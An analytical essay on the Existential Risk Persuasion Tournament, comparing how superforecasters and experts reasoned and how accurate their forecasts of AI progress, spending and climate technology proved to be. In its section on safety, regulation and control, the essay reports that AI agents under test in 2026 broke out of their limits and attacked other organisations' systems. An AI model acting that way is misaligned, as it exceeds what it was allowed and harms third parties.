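The superforecasters' medians were 0.225% for extinction by 2100, 13% for AGI by 2070 and 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. These imply a 0.11% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI didn't arrive by 2070. The AI experts' medians of 2%, 20% and 6% imply a 1% chance. Both results are possible, since AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100 and narrower systems could also be dangerous. A negative result would have suggested a contradiction. The check is approximate because these are medians and the conditional question covered extinction from any cause.

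The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among the risks, they gave AI the largest share of both. In the postmortem survey, they put nuclear risk first when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. These answers are consistent with their forecasts if the superforecasters thought existing spending neglected AI. Their extinction forecasts, which were higher for AI than for nuclear weapons, would also justify giving AI more of the extra money.

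### Strong and weak passages

The team summaries are a poor test of whether individual forecasters treated the opposing case fairly because the organisers told every team to include arguments for both higher and lower forecasts. The other standards are more useful here.

The table applies them to four passages about catastrophe or extinction caused by AI, two arguing for lower forecasts and two for higher ones. The passages are divided this way because the summaries rarely identify whether a superforecaster or an expert made an argument. On each side, the strong passage contains some of the most specific checkable evidence, and the weak passage makes an important claim without any.

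| Case | Passage | Evidence to check | Response to the other side | Path to a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, strong | Team 344's estimates of the populations of the Sahara and uncontacted tribes | Population figures | Answers scenarios in which AI has to hunt people down | None |
| Lower, weak | Team 337's doubt that all AI systems would have "ill intent" | None | Misses the main argument, which doesn't require ill intent | None |
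| Higher, strong | Team 344's report that Hypermind forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress on safety | Forecasts and benchmark results | Admits that the safety result is isolated | None |
| Higher, weak | Team 338's suggestion that AGI could develop technologies "not currently contemplated" | None | Answers the claim that known weapons would leave survivors | None |

Team 344's population estimates are good evidence because they bear directly on the tournament's threshold for extinction, and a critic could check them. The Hypermind result is also specific enough for a critic to examine.

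Team 337's remark about intent is weak even if true, because a single dangerous system could be enough. Team 338's suggestion is relevant but almost impossible to test. The team could have improved it by counting how often new weapons had surprised experts over periods of several decades, which would at least have provided a base rate to argue about.

Both strong passages come from the same team, so the quality of the reasoning may have varied more between teams than between people with high and low forecasts, though four short excerpts can't establish much. The excerpts also leave out parts of the original discussions, which may have included evidence for claims that look unsupported here.

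None of the four passages explains how a forecaster got from the evidence to a probability. Ten thousand people living out of reach is a reason to lower an extinction forecast, but we can't tell from that figure whether to lower it by a tenth or by a factor of a hundred.

A few passages about the arrival of advanced AI were better. Team 337 used a Wikipedia list of old, overoptimistic predictions to suggest probabilities that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by each date. The probabilities are consistent across dates, and readers can look up the list. However, it probably includes many predictions that became famous because they failed. A proper base rate would also count successful predictions, and the team would still need to explain why that rate led to 15–40% for 2050 instead of, say, 5–20%.

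Team 340's calculation of algorithmic progress is easier to follow. If efficiency improves 44-fold every seven years, it improves by a factor of 44^(n/7) in n years. The team's factors of 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030 correspond to 11 and 17 years of progress. Counted from AlexNet in late 2012, those periods end around the beginning of 2024 and 2030. Continuing to the end of those years would give factors of about 660 and 16,800. The choice of date makes a large difference, and readers can spot it only because the team gave its starting figures. Team 337 was similarly open about its forecasters' outdated chip prices.

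### Hadshar's comparison with Cotra

Hadshar, who had put the XPT's forecasts into Cotra's model, also wrote a personal assessment in 2023 of which inputs were more plausible. She called it subjective, and aimed to judge the explicit arguments on each side instead of doing independent research. She had worked with the Forecasting Research Institute since November 2022 and disclosed this as a possible source of bias. The institute didn't review the assessment.

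| Input | Forecasts she found more plausible | Her best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar in 2025 | Cotra's | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | Cotra's | Close to Cotra's 2.5 |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2025 | Cotra's | $650 million |
| Years for spending to double | Cotra's | 3 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | XPT forecasters' | 1.3–2.3 |

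Hadshar thought Cotra and the superforecasters had both underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025, but that Cotra would be closer. She started with Epoch's estimate that the best chips provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per dollar, a number that was growing tenfold each decade. Extending that trend gave a figure about 1.6 times Cotra's and 8.5 times the superforecasters' median for 2024.

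The XPT teams arguably gave the fuller argument about the long-run fall in prices. Cotra expected large reductions mainly because of possible new technologies such as optical computing. The teams considered these too, but also mentioned physical limits, the increasing difficulty of progress, shortages of rare materials, catastrophes and a shift towards improving computer memory. Cotra didn't discuss materials or memory. She warned that her hardware forecasts were the ones most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she hadn't read the industry's technical reports or interviewed hardware experts.

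Hadshar nevertheless chose a figure close to Cotra's, the most aggressive one from the XPT. She gave the XPT forecasts little weight because their predictions for 2024 and 2030 seemed so wrong. This is a reasonable way to choose between forecasters, but it doesn't address their arguments, since someone can be badly wrong about chip prices in 2024 and still have a good reason to expect physical limits by 2070.

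The same issue affected her assessment of spending. She thought Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was somewhat too high, and noted that Cotra had become less confident in it. But she thought the XPT forecasts were much too low, since Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had cost $50 million in 2022, more than the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024. She also thought the XPT forecasters might have missed Cotra's point that unreleased models could cost two to eight times as much as published ones. For her own estimate she chose $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million and main forecast of $1 billion, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary.

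Hadshar found several weaknesses in Cotra's argument about later spending growth. Cotra assumed that companies would clearly see the reward for building transformative AI, and Hadshar considered this an upper bound rather than a typical case. She had the same objection to using the Manhattan and Apollo projects as guides to spending in 2100, because governments might never get involved on that scale. She also argued that a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated. She still lengthened Cotra's doubling time only from 2.5 to 3 years, and again mostly ignored the XPT forecasts, whose median was 8.4 years.

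The spending forecasts are easy to judge unfairly in hindsight. One commenter pointed out that participants wrote in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT or any serious information about GPT-4 had come out. Another replied that participants should have known about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, about half of which was for computing. On this commenter's reading, even the most aggressive forecasters expected the largest training run in 2032 to cost only $140 million.

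This criticism fairly uses information that participants could have found, but it misreads the forecast. The "most aggressive" figures were the median of participants' 95th-percentile estimates, so many participants gave higher ones. An investment also pays for many training runs over several years, so it isn't directly comparable with the cost of one. Still, it is reasonable to ask why forecasts of spending relied so heavily on past training costs when companies had already committed much more money.

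Hadshar favoured the XPT forecasters over Cotra only on algorithmic progress, and mostly because of evidence from outside the tournament. Cotra had started from a study in which algorithmic efficiency doubled every 13 to 16 months, then assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers can optimise more directly for a narrow test. In a newer paper, Erdil and Besiroglu found a doubling every nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Hadshar's earlier work, added that measuring progress on existing tests does not capture entirely new abilities. Hadshar thought Cotra's adjustment was probably larger than the effect Kokotajlo described, but she still shortened Cotra's halving times by 35%.

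That made her estimate consistent with the superforecasters' 1.6 years, though she considered the two only loosely comparable. Their number therefore looked more plausible, but this doesn't mean they gave better reasons for it.

With Hadshar's inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 53% chance that developers can afford to train transformative AI by 2050, up from 46% with Cotra's own. Hadshar didn't adopt this as her forecast, partly because she hadn't assessed how much computation the training would require. One commenter argued that the computation requirement was by far the most important input, and that a reasonable alternative to Cotra's assumption about it would give a median date of around 2030. Hadshar agreed that it mattered more than the other inputs, but replied that for anyone who accepted Cotra's assumption, the XPT inputs would move the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

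Hadshar's work with the organisers gave her a reason to favour the XPT forecasters, so it probably doesn't explain why she preferred Cotra on four inputs out of five. Her assessment is good evidence that the XPT's spending forecasts lacked adequate support. It is weaker evidence about the overall quality of the arguments, because she based much of the comparison on errors in the near-term numbers. It also doesn't compare the tournament's experts with its superforecasters, since Cotra's forecasts came from her own report rather than from the tournament.

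### Outside evaluations

The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the tournament's working paper. *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) is dated 29 July, and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) is dated 1 August. Both evaluators are identified by number instead of name.

The Unjournal later used the language model Claude 4.5 to compare the evaluators' suggestions with changes in the published study. The output, *Deep Analysis*, is labelled as unverified, so its list of criticisms is only a provisional guide. The list includes the choice of experts, the lack of training, the methods for eliciting forecasts of rare events, and possible bias from participants dropping out. Its statistical criticisms include confidence intervals that didn't capture the full uncertainty and no estimate of how far forecasts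 depended on one another. According to the comparison, the organisers gave no written response to the evaluations.

Most of these criticisms concern the study, not the participants' reasoning. The exception is anchoring on the earlier forecasts in the background material. If someone picked one of those numbers and then looked for arguments to support it, the rationale wouldn't be the real reason for the forecast. Readers couldn't tell from the text, since an argument written to justify a number can look just like one that led to it.

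The drop-out criticism also applies to the rationales, because some of the published forecasts may come from people who never had to defend their reasons to the other group. In a footnote from the 2025 journal article, included in *Deep Analysis*, the organisers report that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, which matches the reported drop-out rates. They add that their analyses include data from people who left, where relevant.

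The evaluators also asked for the data to be shared, and the journal article apparently came with a replication package. If the package links each person's forecasts across dates, researchers could count the participants who gave a higher probability for 2030 than for 2050 and check whether removing them changes the medians.

The Unjournal asks evaluators to rate papers as percentiles, so a rating of 70 means the evaluator judged a paper better than 70% of recent serious research in its area. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, found an average overall rating of 67 for research on catastrophic risks and forecasting, based on nine ratings. Evaluators in this area often disagreed. On a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.22 across four papers, compared with 0.52 across all 49 papers in the dataset. Reinstein produced the analysis with AI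 assistance and described it as preliminary. If the low agreement is real, two evaluators' ratings of a forecasting study are weak evidence of its quality.

Nobody appears to have published a blind or automated rating of the XPT rationales. Without one, there is no good basis for claiming that either superforecasters or experts reasoned better, that people with low forecasts reasoned more carefully than people with high ones, or that discussion improved the rationales. Karger's impression that every group included high-quality contributors is informative, but he knew who had written what.

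To have the rationales rated fairly, researchers would need to hide the forecasts at first, as well as the writers' names. Raters who saw a 20% forecast of extinction could guess which side the writer was on, and might judge the reasons by whether they agreed with the number. The researchers could ask raters to assess the evidence and predict what number it supports, then reveal the forecast to see whether the two matched. They would need the individual rationales for this, not just the team summaries.

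## Which group was more accurate on the questions that have resolved?

Neither group was clearly more accurate overall. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 XPT questions had resolved, and superforecasters and experts got nearly identical scores on them in a study the Forecasting Research Institute published that September. The experts' forecasts of AI progress were better, but their published forecasts of climate technology were worse.

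The 38 questions covered biological weapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The AI questions included scores on standard tests and other signs of progress. Participants stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, so they were forecasting between two and three years ahead, roughly the timescale superforecasters are used to.

For the main comparison, the institute scored experts on questions in their own field, so the experts who forecast the price of hydrogen were different people from those who forecast AI test scores. The study also compared participants with the college graduates surveyed outside the tournament, with two simple forecasting rules, and with the participants' median forecasts.

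### Putting different forecasts on one scale

Some XPT questions asked for the probability of an event, and others asked for a quantity, such as a price or a test score. The Brier score, the squared error of a probability, works only for the first type. For quantities, participants gave a range of estimates, and errors on different questions can't be added when their units differ, as with dollars per kilogram of hydrogen and tonnes of carbon dioxide.

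Brier scores are also hard to interpret even where they apply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives an example in which superforecasters scored 0.086 and the best language models scored 0.103. Most people would not know whether that gap of 0.017 is large or small.

The accuracy study reports its gaps in standard deviations, which show how large a difference is relative to the usual spread of scores. To standardise a score, analysts usually subtract the average score on that question and divide by the standard deviation. If the average error on a question is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10, someone with an error of 0.10 did one standard deviation better than average. Analysts can do the same with errors in dollars or tonnes, then average each person's results over all the questions they answered.

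Standardising scores on each question separately can make trivial differences look important. If an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 3% gets 0.0009. If most participants' scores fall in the same narrow range, that difference could count as much as the difference between a good and a terrible forecast of AI progress. Many of the resolved XPT questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

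### The overall scores

The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the most accurate group would beat a randomly chosen member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

The study found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. This is good evidence against a large overall lead for either group, but the study could easily have missed a small one. With 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, the margin of error on the difference between their average scores would be about 0.3 standard deviations either way, even if every participant's score were independent. The true margin is probably wider, because teammates read the same comments and only the specialists in a field counted as experts on its questions.

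Both groups did far better than the college graduates, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. However, the graduates answered a survey, while XPT participants had months to do research and read other people's reasons. Some of the gap must come from this extra work, but the study can't separate its effect from the effects of skill or knowledge.

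Individual superforecasters and experts did not, on the whole, beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change does very well on such questions, but it gives no warning when something unusual is about to happen.

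Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy over individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they didn't beat extrapolating from past trends.

The median helps because some people guess too high and others too low. If three people forecast $4, $7 and $12 for something that turns out to cost $7.50, their errors average $2.83, but the median is off by only 50 cents. A median can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, though. If the three had forecast $3, $4 and $5, the median would have been off by $3.50, the same as their average error. Participants made this kind of shared mistake about both AI and climate technology.

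### AI progress

Both groups underestimated AI on the four benchmarks for which the institute reports probabilities, and superforecasters underestimated it more. A benchmark is a standard set of problems used to compare AI systems. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result that AI systems later achieved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
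| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Reading comprehension on long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance in the leading contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

For test scores, these percentages presumably give the probability of a result at least as high as the real one, and for the Olympiad, the probability of a gold by 2025. Someone whose median forecast of a test score was exactly right would have given 50%, so the test-score percentages should be compared with 50% rather than 100%. By that standard, the experts did well on QuALITY, and their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low but not absurd.

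The Olympiad was the largest surprise for both groups. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, a result that the superforecasters had given about a 1 in 43 chance and the experts about 1 in 12.

A good forecaster can be surprised this much once, but four surprises in the same direction are more worrying. All four results landed in the top 20.1% of the superforecasters' expected range. If the benchmarks were independent, that would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster only about once in 600 attempts. For the experts, all four landed in the top 43.5%, which would happen about once in 28 attempts.

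But the benchmarks weren't independent. The same advances in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and probably helped with the Olympiad too. If all four are counted as a single surprise, the superforecasters gave it a probability of about 1 in 10 and the experts about 1 in 4. The right figure for each group is somewhere between this and the one that assumes independence. Either way, the experts' forecasts were closer to what happened, though also too cautious.

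The experts' figures may come from a small number of people, as they did on the AGI questions. If so, replacing one or two of those people could have changed the experts' probabilities noticeably. The superforecasters' figures are probably less sensitive to such changes.

Evidence from outside the XPT also suggests that superforecasters were slow to adjust to AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the result on MATH was in "the far right tail" of their predictions. Forecasters recruited through Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated.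 By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

This confirmation is only partly independent, because Steinhardt's assessment of the second year used the XPT's own forecasts for MATH and MMLU. Counting it alongside the institute's study would count some of the same forecasts twice. The first year's results are independent of the XPT and were available before it ended. Team 344 cited them, but the superforecasters' medians were still too low.

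Forecasters in a different, later survey did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews their predictions of AI scores for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6% after a correction. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

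Two of that survey's five medians were almost exactly right, which counts against the idea that forecasters always badly underestimate AI. But its respondents knew about the progress that had surprised XPT participants, and they were forecasting over a shorter period, so their accuracy doesn't show that they would have done better in 2022.

### Climate technology

XPT participants expected much faster progress in climate technology than occurred, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

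| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The experts' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen was $4 too low, and the superforecasters' was $3 too low. The actual cost was more than twice what the experts had expected.

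The forecasts for carbon capture were much worse. The superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. In tonnes, the experts' error was almost double the superforecasters'. The errors are closer on a logarithmic scale, which compares forecasts by ratio, because a 32-fold overestimate is already very large.

Carbon capture is also an example of how a simple rule, such as forecasting no change, can beat people who know a subject well. The amount captured in 2022 can't have been less than zero, so unless it fell between 2022 and 2024, a forecast of no change would have been wrong by at most 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median was wrong by 0.31 million. Companies had announced ambitious plans for new plants, and forecasters who assumed those plans would be carried out would have expected far too much.

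In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, where progress was faster than almost anyone expected, and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slower. The experts may have expected faster change because specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they study. If so, they might have been more accurate about AI partly because it happened to be the field that sped up.

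Four benchmarks and two climate technologies are too few to establish a general tendency like this. The AI specialists and climate specialists were also different people, and the AI specialists may have known more about what was coming. The superforecasters were not consistently cautious, since they also overestimated both climate technologies by a wide margin.

### Why the experts' lead on AI didn't decide the result

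The four AI benchmarks were only about a tenth of the 38 resolved questions. Even if the experts had beaten the superforecasters by a full standard deviation on all four and tied with them on the other 34, their overall lead would have been 4/38, or about 0.11 standard deviations, with every question counted equally. This is smaller than the difference of 0.18 between the XPT's most and least accurate groups, which was not statistically significant.

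A slightly worse record on the other questions would also cancel such a lead. If the experts were half a standard deviation better on the four benchmarks but only 0.06 standard deviations worse on the remaining questions, the groups would tie. The experts' larger errors on hydrogen and carbon capture would have offset part of the lead.

On many of the other questions, neither group had much chance to be more accurate than the other. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, everyone who gave it a low probability gets a good score. Similarly, if a quantity barely changes, a forecaster who understands the subject may give the same answer as one who copied last year's figure.

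A simple rule that predicted no change must have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose by more than either group expected. It still did at least as well as individual participants over all 38 questions. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of who understood AI. The four AI benchmarks are better evidence of that than the tie, although they are few and closely related.

### Did accurate forecasters have different views on extinction?

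One aim of the XPT was to test whether people who forecast the near future well also hold distinctive views about the distant future. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low probabilities of extinction, readers would have had some reason to favour those forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median forecasts of the risks by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals around the medians. It also calculated the correlation between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of each long-run risk. It found that all the correlations were close to zero, meaning there was little straight-line relationship between accuracy and the forecasts, and that none was statistically significant.

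How much this tells us depends on the number of people. The table gives approximate figures for several sample sizes, calculated from the standard formula for correlations. The third column shows the 95% margin of error if the measured correlation is zero. The last column shows the weakest true correlation that a study would detect four times out of five.

| Sample | People | Margin of error | Detectable correlation |
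|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 169 | ±0.15 | 0.21 |
| Those who completed all four stages | 111 | ±0.19 | 0.26 |
| Superforecasters | 89 | ±0.21 | 0.29 |
| Experts | 80 | ±0.22 | 0.31 |
| AI experts | 32 | ±0.35 | 0.48 |

With all 169 participants, the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.3 if there was one, but it could easily have missed one of 0.1. Missing a relationship that weak wouldn't matter much in practice, because even a correlation of 0.2 would mean that accuracy accounted for only 4% of the variation in people's risk forecasts. For the AI experts alone, the margin of error is so wide that the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

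The formula assumes that the study measured each person's forecasting ability perfectly. It couldn't have, because participants answered only some of the shorter-run questions and luck affected their scores. If half of the variation in accuracy scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between ability and risk forecasts would show up as about 0.21. The study would then have had roughly a one in five chance of failing to detect it, even with every participant included.

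Accuracy across all 38 questions may also be the wrong measure for forecasts of AI risk. Participants' scores depended partly on questions about hydrogen prices and biological weapons, and skill at forecasting those has no obvious connection to any particular view of AI. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant. As a group, the AI experts gave higher probabilities both to the benchmark results and to extinction caused by AI. But a comparison of two groups can't show that the two beliefs go together among individuals. Testing that would require comparing people within each group.

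Because the correlations are near zero, short-run accuracy cannot be used to choose between the 3% and 0.38% forecasts for AI extinction. Giving more weight to participants with good short-run records would not have moved the combined forecast far in either direction, while weighting participants by their reciprocal scores would have lowered it.

### What will resolve in 2030

The institute doesn't appear to have updated these results since September 2025, and it expects the next large group of questions to resolve in 2030. The questions on the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from the air will show whether participants were wrong about the direction of climate technology or only about its timing. Others cover American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the software industry's share of the US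 economy.

Some of these questions will be much more useful than others for comparing the two groups' accuracy. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the outcome will provide almost no evidence about which group forecast better. The question of whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists could provide a lot of evidence, because the superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%.

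A yes on that question would be much stronger evidence than a no. The experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm it by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%, so if he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times as much probability as the experts (99% against 91%). It would take about 25 independent results like that to favour the superforecasters as strongly as one affirmation would favour the experts.

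## Have events supported the reasons either group gave?

Events have weakened several of the arguments for slow AI progress, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI could kill most or all people. Although the experts forecast AI benchmarks better, a forecast can turn out right for a bad reason. For example, some forecasters in 2022 hoped that quantum computing would speed up AI. Anyone who predicted high scores on the MATH benchmark for that reason would have done well, even though the scores came from language models running on ordinary chips.

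We therefore have to test each argument separately, by asking what we should have seen by late 2026 if it were true and what we should have seen if it were false. We can't yet test many of the arguments this way. Karger and colleagues had warned before the tournament that existential risk offers only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", meaning that few near-term events reliably indicate what will happen in the long run.

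The table sorts the main arguments by how well events have supported them. It doesn't score the two groups, because the team summaries rarely identify who made an argument.

| Argument in 2022 | Used to support | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs will grow slowly | Later AI | Contradicted so far |
| Recent progress is hype, as in earlier decades | Later AI | Contradicted for specific abilities, open for AGI |
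| Quantum computing will speed up AI | Earlier AI | Contradicted so far |
| AI keeps reaching milestones sooner than forecasters expect | Earlier AI | Supported |
| Competition between rich companies will raise spending | Earlier AI | Supported |
| Scaling will stall without breakthroughs | Later AI | Mixed |
| Safety work will keep pace | Lower risk | Mixed |
| Governments will regulate in time | Lower risk | Mixed |
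| People won't give AI control of anything dangerous | Lower risk | Mixed |
| Killing everyone is too difficult | Lower risk | Untested |
| AI would have no motive to kill everyone | Lower risk | Untested |
| A self-improving AI could become overwhelming within months | Higher risk | Untested |

### Scaling and breakthroughs

Most of the nine teams recorded doubts that developers could reach AGI by training larger networks on more data. If current methods were close to their limits in 2022, extra computing power should have produced smaller and smaller improvements since then, but so far the improvements have remained large. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that he once suspected language models were the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights of their own. He dropped that objection once they could solve important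 open problems in mathematics, and he now says they "continue to improve dramatically with increasing computation".

But developers have also changed how they use the computation. In 2022, language models learned mostly by predicting the next word of existing text. Since then, developers have added reasoning training, in which a model writes out a long series of steps towards an answer and gets a reward if the answer is correct. Epoch AI's survey of 2025 forecasts gives the starting score on FrontierMath as 2%, or 24% after the arrival of o3, an OpenAI model trained this way.

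Whether reasoning training counts as a breakthrough depends on which team's version of the argument we test. Team 337 recorded the view that AGI would need something better than deep learning. Reasoning training is still deep learning, so AI has come much further without a replacement than that view would suggest. Team 340 expected AGI to need at least one paradigm shift, and someone who agreed could fairly call reasoning training the first. This version is hard to refute because the published excerpts don't define a paradigm shift, so its supporters can count any large advance as one.

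Even if this counts as a breakthrough, it doesn't support the late dates forecasters gave for AGI. The argument that AGI is far away because it needs breakthroughs also assumes that breakthroughs will come slowly, and this one came about two years after the tournament closed.

It also doesn't show that no more paradigm shifts are needed. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes two well-informed observers who changed their timelines in opposite directions. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general intelligence in AI and had often deflated optimistic predictions, shortened his because researchers had made progress on what he saw as the main obstacles. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel lengthened his because he saw no easy way to make models learn on the job as people do. Patel's objection is more useful than a general appeal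 to paradigm shifts because a model that got steadily better at a job by doing it would answer the objection.

### Was AI overhyped again?

Some superforecasters suspected that the latest excitement about AI was excessive, like the optimistic predictions of the previous 75 years. If so, forecasts by people who followed AI closely should have been too high. But in Epoch AI's survey for 2025, the median forecasts were close to the results on four of the five benchmarks and clearly too low on the fifth.

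A more recent test had a similar result. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the system completes with a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within 18 days, METR's chart showed more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected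 over eight months. The model may have had this ability before the survey opened, so the increase is better evidence of how far behind the panel was than of how fast AI progressed in those 18 days.

AI has also become better at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, when the remaining difference was far from statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, for the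 first time. De Neufville also thinks AI forecasters are now close to the best humans, but he works with a company that builds them.

These results contradict the claim that recent progress was mostly hype. They don't refute the base rate behind that claim, which came largely from failed predictions of human-level AI. Nobody has yet built a system that most experts accept as AGI, and "hype" may still describe some of what developers say about how close it is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

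### Spending

Both groups forecast slow growth in spending on training runs, and these forecasts proved wrong almost immediately. The superforecasters' median for the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4 had already cost $50 million in 2022. In Hadshar's comparison with Epoch's model, the top of the range for yearly growth in spending was 11% for the superforecasters and 19.5% for the experts. If GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, as team 341 reported, spending grew by about 230% a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but 230% is so far above both ranges that the exact figure hardly matters.

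The reasons behind the forecasts have held up no better than the forecasts themselves. Team 336 expected tighter budgets and thought that cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually offset the growth in model size. Some members of team 340 thought companies were reaching diminishing returns. According to the Hindustan Times, a handful of companies have spent huge sums on scaling up language models, and this spending has driven much of AI's progress. Cheaper computing seems to have encouraged companies to buy more of it.

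Team 336 had also recorded the better argument, that "players with deep pockets" were competing hard to sell AI products. Team 343 added that companies had only begun to make money from AI and would pay for larger projects as it created value. The team's median for 2024 was still only $25 million, lower than the superforecasters', which suggests it gave these reasons almost no weight.

One of the slow-growth arguments is harder to dismiss. Team 340 suggested that developers might move to modular systems made of many small parts trained separately, so that total spending could rise while each run stayed cheap. The tournament asked about the largest single run, so a company's total budget doesn't test this argument. The forecasts for 2050 could also still come true. The superforecasters' inputs imply that the largest run that year would cost about $300 million, which is growth of less than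 7% a year from GPT-4's cost in 2022. That now looks very unlikely, but a long collapse in investment could produce it.

### Safety, regulation and control

In 2026, AI agents that leading companies were testing broke out of their intended limits and attacked other organisations' computer systems. The companies should have been able to prevent this if safety work had kept pace with AI capabilities. The argument that safety research would grow may still be correct, but research can grow quickly and still fall further behind those capabilities.

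The incidents also fit a more optimistic view, that AI would become dangerous gradually. A forecaster who held it would have predicted smaller accidents first, with time to respond to them. None of the incidents came close to the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on whether developers can fix the underlying problem or only the particular failure, and it is too early to tell.

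The argument that people won't give AI control of anything dangerous has held up less well, because the agents attacked systems that nobody had given them control of. Team 341 had pointed out in 2022 that an AI could get access by hacking. The narrower claim that no government will give an AI sole authority over nuclear weapons still holds, as far as anyone outside the armed forces can tell. But LEAP's panelists seem to expect people to give AI control of much else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they most often expected a serious AI accident to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems.

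Team 337's optimists predicted that governments would act if AI became a risk. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive shows that a government can restrict a leading AI system quickly when it wants to. But Anthropic had already released both models, and the directive limited who could use them without making them safer.

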